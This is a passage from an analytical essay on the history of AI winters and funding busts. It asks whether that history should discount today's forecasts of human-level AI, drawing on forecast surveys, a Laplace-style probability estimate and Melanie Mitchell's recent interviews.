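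The best evidence on what happened to individual systems comes from Gill (1995), *Early Expert-Systems*, which took a catalogue of commercial applications compiled in 1987 and followed up on an important subset by telephone. By 1992 most of these had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, while about a third were thriving. Gill's analysis suggests that the short-lived systems generally failed because users didn't accept them, the developers left, nobody managed the move from development to maintenance, or the company's priorities changed, rather than because of technical performance or cost.

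This counts against brittleness as the main reason companies gave up working systems, though it doesn't rule it out. The catalogue listed applications that somebody considered worth listing, so it would have left out projects that broke down in testing. A system that constantly needs new rules also depends heavily on the people who wrote the old ones. Even DEC, the great success story, had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems by 1989. Gill classes the loss of developers as a management problem, but it would have done less damage if the programs could have learned or handled new cases by themselves.

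Senator includes all these causes and adds a more basic one, that expert systems often automated only a small part of a job. A program that diagnoses diseases saves a doctor little time, because doctors spend most of their day on other things. Even a perfect expert system with plenty of common sense could therefore have disappointed its buyers.

DARPA's first big cuts had little to do with AI. In December 1985 President Reagan signed a law that forced automatic reductions in federal spending, and by the following July the budget of DARPA's computing office was 31 percent smaller. Strategic Computing's AI research lost less than a tenth of its money in 1986 and more than made up the loss in 1987. The deep cuts to AI began after the mathematician Jack Schwartz took over the office in November 1987. Symbolics's sales were already falling by then, so Schwartz can't have started the commercial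 collapse, although he made things worse for researchers.

Schwartz's reasons were technical. He believed that AI was possible in principle, but that existing methods did not scale to larger problems and more money would not produce the missing ideas. He compared the effort to rowing to the moon. He made the deepest cuts to expert systems, kept funding speech recognition, where he saw progress, and began to fund neural networks. His policy is the best support in the American record for Mitchell's view that funders withdrew because AI's methods fell short. It also shows how much depended on one official, since his predecessor had been raising the budget for expert systems on much the same evidence.

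### Where the rules went

Expert systems remained in use. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 in use, and 97 percent of the papers describing them had appeared since 1986. Gill's results suggest that some may have stopped running soon after publication.

The technique stayed in use after the name faded. Haigh writes that programmers in the 1990s called the same idea "business logic", and that rules became central to network security. Oracle and other database companies built rule processing into their products. A bank, for example, can set its payment software to hold any large transfer to a new account until a clerk approves it. This rule has the same IF and THEN as the ones for the cooker, but it runs inside the system that already holds the bank's records. It is also less brittle, because it covers one narrow decision and passes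 doubtful cases to a person. People who had worked in the AI industry told Phillips that they stopped calling a program AI once it succeeded. Counting only products sold as AI therefore exaggerates the failure.

### One winter, two, or a cycle?

Writers on AI divide the same decades very differently. Henry Kautz, a computer scientist, dates the first AI summer from 1948 to 1966, ending it seven years before the Lighthill report. Senator places the first winter between the mid-1970s and 1980 and the second between the late 1980s and the mid-1990s. Haigh counts only one winter, which lasts until about 2010. Jean-Marie Chauvet proposes a 30-year cycle, but Mitchell's two winters began only about 15 years apart, so they can't both mark the same point in it. One argument from 2025 is that there was also a forgotten wave of enthusiasm for the Semantic Web, a project to label web pages so that programs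 could reason about their contents. Most of that wave would fall in the middle of Haigh's winter. Agar revises the story of the Lighthill report but still describes a pattern of boom and bust.

These dates differ partly because the writers count different things. The second winter was short if measured by DARPA's spending on AI, which was cut deeply in 1988 and 1989 and had partly recovered by 1991. The first winter is hard to find in American budgets. If measured by the number of people involved, there was no winter in the 1970s, since membership of the main American AI group grew throughout that decade, but the second winter was very long because conference attendance took about 25 years to recover.

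The downturn looks longer still when measured by publications. In Google's collection of digitised books, mentions of artificial intelligence had fallen by 2010 to less than a third of their 1980s peak and were still falling. But this measure tracks use of the term more than the amount of research, and many researchers of the time avoided the term. The trend also varied by country. In South Korea, AI publications and funding rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

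Judged by what AI could do, there was hardly a second winter. In the late 1980s IBM extended its statistical methods from speech recognition to translation, with excellent results. By the end of the 1990s an ordinary personal computer could take dictation, and banks were using neural networks from Bell Labs to read handwritten cheques. Haigh himself says that AI became more varied once researchers lost faith in the old methods. This progress is compatible with a collapse in funding and prestige, but the word "winter" is misleading if it suggests that the technology stood still in the 1990s.

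Two downturns would be too few to establish a regular period even if everyone agreed on their dates. A looser cycle, in which each phase helps to cause the next, has better support. Feigenbaum's first expert system, DENDRAL, worked out the structure of molecules, which Lighthill had counted as useful automation. It also relied on the detailed, narrow human knowledge that he thought made programs succeed. The 1980s boom thus grew out of a lesson researchers had drawn from the disappointments of general-purpose AI. Roland and Shiman describe a similar succession, in which hopes moved from machine translation to speech recognition and then to expert systems as each failed to deliver. In their account, the branches of AI take turns, and the field as a whole need not rise and fall together.

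Politics strongly influenced the timing. Strategic Computing got its money in 1983 because DARPA's director connected it to Reagan's military build-up and to fears in Congress about Japan. The 1985 spending law cut computing research of every kind. Like the Mansfield Amendment, the law was not a response to AI researchers' promises.

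## Does the history count against today's forecasts of human-level AI?

Many people take the record of booms and busts as a reason to discount whatever AI forecasters predict now. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder of research, had met this view and wanted to know whether it was sound. The argument runs like this:

1. In past booms, AI researchers expected human-level AI much too soon.
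2. They did so because of errors that people still make.
3. So today's forecasts of human-level AI are probably too early as well.

Mitchell supplies both premises in her 2021 paper, where the errors are the four fallacies. Even if today's forecasts are overconfident, it doesn't follow that human-level AI is far away or that funding will fall. A forecaster who is 90 percent sure of human-level AI by 2030, on evidence that supports only 40 percent, is overconfident even if it arrives in 2029. And investors can lose large sums on a technology that later works, as they did with internet companies in 2000.

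Senator uses past winters to draw conclusions about the current boom in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. His conclusions are about research and investment, and he explicitly leaves aside whether the models will reach human level. Other sceptics in 2026 made arguments that don't depend on the history of winters. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that "superintelligence" is a science-fiction term, and that many of the young people who worry about it have never done engineering work. Gebru and Bender (2026), in *主張：「超知能」近づく？*, argue that recent hacking incidents resulted from poor security and that AI's mathematical results were less novel than they looked.

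### How much can two winters show?

Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for estimating a chance from very few cases. Suppose that every boom has the same unknown probability $p$ of ending in a bust, and that all values of $p$ between 0 and 1 are equally plausible at the start. After $s$ busts in $n$ booms, the probability that the next boom ends in a bust is

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

Mitchell counts two busts after two booms. The probability of getting both is $p^2$, so each value of $p$ now has a weight proportional to $p^2$, and the average value of $p$ is

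$$\frac{\int_0^1 p \cdot p^2\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^2\,dp} = \frac{1/4}{1/3} = \frac{3}{4}$$

If Haigh is right that the 1970s had no AI winter, only one of the two past booms ended in a bust, and Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1/2 chance that the current boom will too. The rule also gives 1/2 when there are no past booms to count, so on Haigh's count the history does not change the estimate. If both booms ended in busts, and the collapse of machine translation in the 1960s counts as a third boom and bust, the estimate rises to 4/5.

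These numbers depend on treating all booms as alike, which is doubtful. They also contain no dates, so even someone certain of another bust could not use them to work out when it would come or whether human-level AI would arrive first.

Failed forecasts outnumber winters, but as evidence they have a different problem. Until human-level AI exists, every forecast whose date has passed will have failed, whether the machine is one year away or fifty. The failures do show that some forecasters were overconfident, but not how far away human-level AI is.

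Muehlhauser's review weakens the argument further, because he found that only one of the two booms had much to do with human-level AI. In his view, the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned from early failures. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about useful programs for narrow jobs. In a collection of published forecasts, he found only three by individuals between 1971 and 1992, and all three extrapolated computing power until it matched an estimate for the human brain.

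He admits that the evidence on the 1980s is mixed, and Japan's Fifth Generation project did have grander aims. But if he is broadly right, the failure of expert systems is mainly evidence about selling such systems and has little bearing on forecasts of human-level AI, so there is only one boom to generalise from.

### Were the famous predictions typical?

Some early researchers were as optimistic as their reputation suggests. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, which meant between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 his estimate was 1978. By 1970 it was about 1994, give or take ten years.

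Other famous quotations look less reliable once Muehlhauser traces them to their origins. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it, and the reporter, Brad Darrach, was careless. He called Alan Turing "Ronald" and thought the robot Shakey could roam the moon for months, when it could barely navigate a straight corridor.

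Shannon is a more awkward case for Mitchell. In 1961, the year of his robot forecast, he told a panel that attempts to simulate thought had met with only "qualified success". He thought that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a new type of computer, which might be very hard to invent. These doubts can be reconciled with his forecast, since he knew what was missing but hoped researchers would solve the problem soon.

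Muehlhauser also defends Simon on the grounds that, in the passage with his famous forecast, Simon expected people to keep jobs that involve rough surroundings or dealing with others face to face. This defence seems too generous, because Simon was explaining who would do which job when machines could do all of them. He wrote that by 1980 machines would "technologically" be capable of any work a man can do, and they were not.

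In the earliest survey Muehlhauser knows of, from 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when computers would show adult human intelligence. Twenty-seven percent said within 20 years, 32 percent 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent more than 50. So Simon's kind of optimism was a minority view by then. But the survey came sixteen years after the Dartmouth workshop, when early hopes had already faded, and nobody has a comparable survey from 1960.

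Optimists may be overrepresented among published forecasters. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, points out that people who expect rapid progress are more likely to become AI experts, and that optimistic predictions are more likely to get published. This is a decent reason to shift published dates somewhat later, but it doesn't depend on the history of AI winters.

The best-known study of the whole record is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They used a database of 257 AI predictions from the 1950s onwards, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. The most common forecast was 15 to 25 years ahead, which fits the old joke that AI is always 20 years away. They also reported that the predictions of experts and non-experts were indistinguishable.

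That last result came from a spreadsheet mistake, as Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, discovered. One column recorded how each person had arrived at a date, and "expert authority" was one of the possible entries. Armstrong and Sotala had evidently treated the 62 predictions with that entry as the experts' and the other 33 as everyone else's. Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil were in both groups. The two authors accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by who had made them:

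| Forecaster | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The habit of predicting human-level AI in about 20 years is therefore strongest among futurists and people who work specifically on general intelligence. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", and they are also skewed toward a few sources. Muehlhauser traced 46 of the 65 forecasts in a related collection to the first AI scientists, a circle of futurists from the 1990s, and a series of interviews by one man in 2011 and 2012.

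Expertise may still not help much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared specialists with superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasting. On 38 questions answered in 2022 and resolved by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall. The tournament also covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, so the result is not specific to AI researchers.

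Muehlhauser was most impressed by Hubert Dreyfus, whose 1965 critique of AI he judged largely correct and "for roughly the right reasons". Dreyfus wrote before the Lighthill report and both of Mitchell's winters, so he could not cite a cycle as evidence. He argued from what the methods of the time could not do.

### Are forecasters still too early?

If the old errors still had the same effect, AI should keep falling short of expectations. Lately it has fallen short of them in some fields and far exceeded them in others. AI Impacts' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* found that text generation and coding had advanced faster than the surveyed experts predicted, while game playing and robotics had advanced more slowly.

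The largest recent miss was in mathematics, where forecasters were too cautious. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Each of the seven problems carries a million-dollar prize. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

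One early success does not make a 60 percent forecast wrong. But AI also nearly met a software forecast months early. METR, a group that tests AI systems, estimates the length of the software tasks that the best model can complete 80 percent of the time, measured in hours of expert human work. The figure was 1.5 hours when the panel's survey opened on 20 April 2026, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3.1 hours.

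AI has progressed faster in mathematics than experts expected, and slower in robotics. This fits Mitchell's warning that what is hard for people may be easy for machines, and vice versa. So the error she described is probably real, but correcting for it would move some forecasts earlier.

Current forecasts also differ too much for one correction to fit them all. Croxton's *'I was seriously wrong'* (November 2026) reported that some experts think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland publish some of the most closely watched forecasts of short timelines. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026), they moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. Their group shortened its estimates slightly again in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Forecasters who revise in both directions are at least responding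 to something other than a fixed belief that AI is 20 years away.

The broader panel is much more cautious, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do agree by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

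These figures assume that AGI happens this century. Comparing them with the surveys Mitchell cited, which gave a 50 percent chance by 2040 to 2060, requires removing that assumption. Multiplying the 80 percent chance that AGI happens this century by the 50 percent chance that, if it does, it happens by 2050 gives an overall chance of 40 percent by 2050. The experts gave a 75 percent chance that it happens before 2065 under the same assumption, so the overall chance would reach 50 percent around 2057. This arithmetic is rough because medians of separate answers don't combine exactly and the definitions differ.

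Still, the 2057 estimate lies inside the range Mitchell quoted in 2021. The experts have not become far more optimistic on this question, and their date has not moved later, as it would have if human-level AI were always 20 years away. They answered in April and May, before the autumn's results in mathematics, and may well answer differently now.

### How the 2021 examples have fared

Mitchell's abstract named three long-promised technologies that had turned out much harder than people expected: self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions.

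Of Mitchell's examples, conversation became outdated the fastest. She finished the paper in mid-2021, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. She now warns that people attribute human qualities to systems like ChatGPT because they produce fluent English, which is a different criticism from saying that machines can't hold a conversation.

Mitchell was right that the forecasts about self-driving cars for 2020 had failed, but the technology did exist on a small scale. In October 2020 Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix, Arizona. The forecasters were badly wrong about how quickly such a service would spread. Housekeeping robots have probably held up best as an example of a hard problem, since AI Impacts found slow progress in robotics, though its assessment covers only the first years after 2016.

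Legg's forecast for the mid-2020s is harder to judge. By the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, AI had not reached human level when the panel answered in spring 2026, and the panel's median expert gave only a one-in-four chance of it by 2039, even assuming it comes this century. Legg's date therefore looks too early, but if such a system appears within a few years, he will have missed by far less than Simon, whose deadline passed in 1980.

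Part of the difficulty is that AI's abilities are so uneven. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, as Digital Journal's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reported. The hypothesis concerns puzzles in which the task is to decide whether a list of conditions, each about three yes-or-no variables, can all hold at once. With $n$ variables there are $2^n$ combinations to try. Cleverer methods need fewer steps, but the hypothesis held that, for some fixed $c$ greater than 0, every method needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps.

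This is closely related to the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill thought would defeat general-purpose AI. The disproof does not make large searches practical, because the number of steps can still grow far too fast for any real computer. But AI systems found a result about the limits of search that researchers studying those limits had not found.

Mitchell describes much more basic failures in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). A chatbot can write a coherent short story and then make strange mistakes when answering questions about it. Another system did well on questions about scientific diagrams even when the testers left out the diagrams, because it had found a shortcut in the wording of the questions.

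Both kinds of evidence bear on human-level AI, but they should not simply cancel out. A mathematician or a proof-checking program can verify a proof line by line, so a model may make any number of mistakes on the way to a correct one. Most work can't be checked this way, and a system that drafts contracts or runs a household has to be right nearly every time. Success at proofs is little evidence of how reliable such a system would be.

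### Could the money run out anyway?

Senator thinks a boom can end in three ways. In "disillusionment", the technology falls short of excessive expectations and funding disappears, as he thinks happened with expert systems. In "realism", the boom fades slowly while people learn what the technology is good for and build it into larger systems. In "explosion", the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world. He hopes for realism and considers it by far the most likely, but he does not rule out that larger models will lead to AGI.

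A scheme that allows for every outcome is not much of a forecast. But its example of an explosion, the internet, is useful because the internet also went through a crash. A boom can evidently disappoint investors and still transform the world, so a collapse in AI funding would not settle whether the optimists were wrong about the technology.

His comparison with the 1980s gives reasons for both concern and confidence. Corporate investment in AI passed $252 billion in 2024, against roughly $1 billion for expert systems in 1985. About 78 percent of organisations used AI for at least one function, but he cites an MIT project's finding that 95 percent of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. Lisp machine makers sold small numbers of computers, mainly to research laboratories. Some of the world's richest companies supply today's AI chips, and customers use these chips alongside their other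 computers.

Funding sources have changed too. Mitchell told Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, that the military funded most American AI research in earlier decades, and that even Google made little money from AI until recently. In the late 1980s, one DARPA official could do serious damage to the field. A winter now would require many investors and customers to lose faith. One person's judgement is less likely to cause that, but it could involve far larger sums.

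Senator also describes how a winter could begin without disappointment. Companies racing each other might release systems without understanding the risks and cause a disaster, after which governments would regulate heavily and funding would disappear. Mitchell's cycle doesn't include this possibility. The technology would have to be powerful enough to do great harm, so this kind of winter could come even if the optimists were right about its abilities.

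### What Mitchell says now

Mitchell has neither repeated nor withdrawn her prediction of continuing springs and winters in her recent answers on where AI is going. In March 2026, Riley mentioned the AI winter and asked how she felt about the field's ups and downs. She replied that it was surprising "how fast this stuff has taken off", then turned to her worries about how people use it. Her interview with Quanta Magazine, published in August, covers the past and future of AI at length but doesn't mention springs or winters.

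Some of her reasons for doubt have changed. About five years earlier, she had told the same interviewer, the mathematician Steven Strogatz, that machines could not transfer their skill to any domain they weren't trained on. A program that had mastered an Atari game had to learn it again if someone moved the paddle by a few pixels. Asked whether this was still true, she answered that language models are "trained on everything", so in some sense they have nothing to transfer. She said she never would have dreamed that training on huge amounts of human language and images could get AI this far.

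Mitchell remains unconvinced that AI is close to human intelligence. She told Riley that dealing with novelty requires something like an internal model of the world, which she doesn't think language models have yet. She calls herself agnostic on whether intelligence needs a body.

Mitchell applies her old argument to the new evidence from mathematics. She asked Strogatz whether success there would mean that machines were on their way to taking over everything, or would be another Deep Blue, a triumph in one field that led nowhere in others. She leaned towards Deep Blue, and doubted that solving all of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős would put the average person's job at risk. She gave the example of radiology, where Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that nobody should train any more because AI would take over within about five years. Ten years later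 there is a shortage of radiologists, because reading scans is only part of the job.

That is a fair criticism of an overconfident forecast, and it doesn't depend on any theory of cycles. It is less clear that the comparison with Deep Blue will hold up, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas general-purpose language models now write both software and proofs. Mitchell spoke before that autumn's proofs, and she was less confident about research than about radiology. Her son is doing a doctorate in machine learning and fears that AI will soon do all the research in his field. When asked about starting out today, she said she didn't know whether she would think the same.
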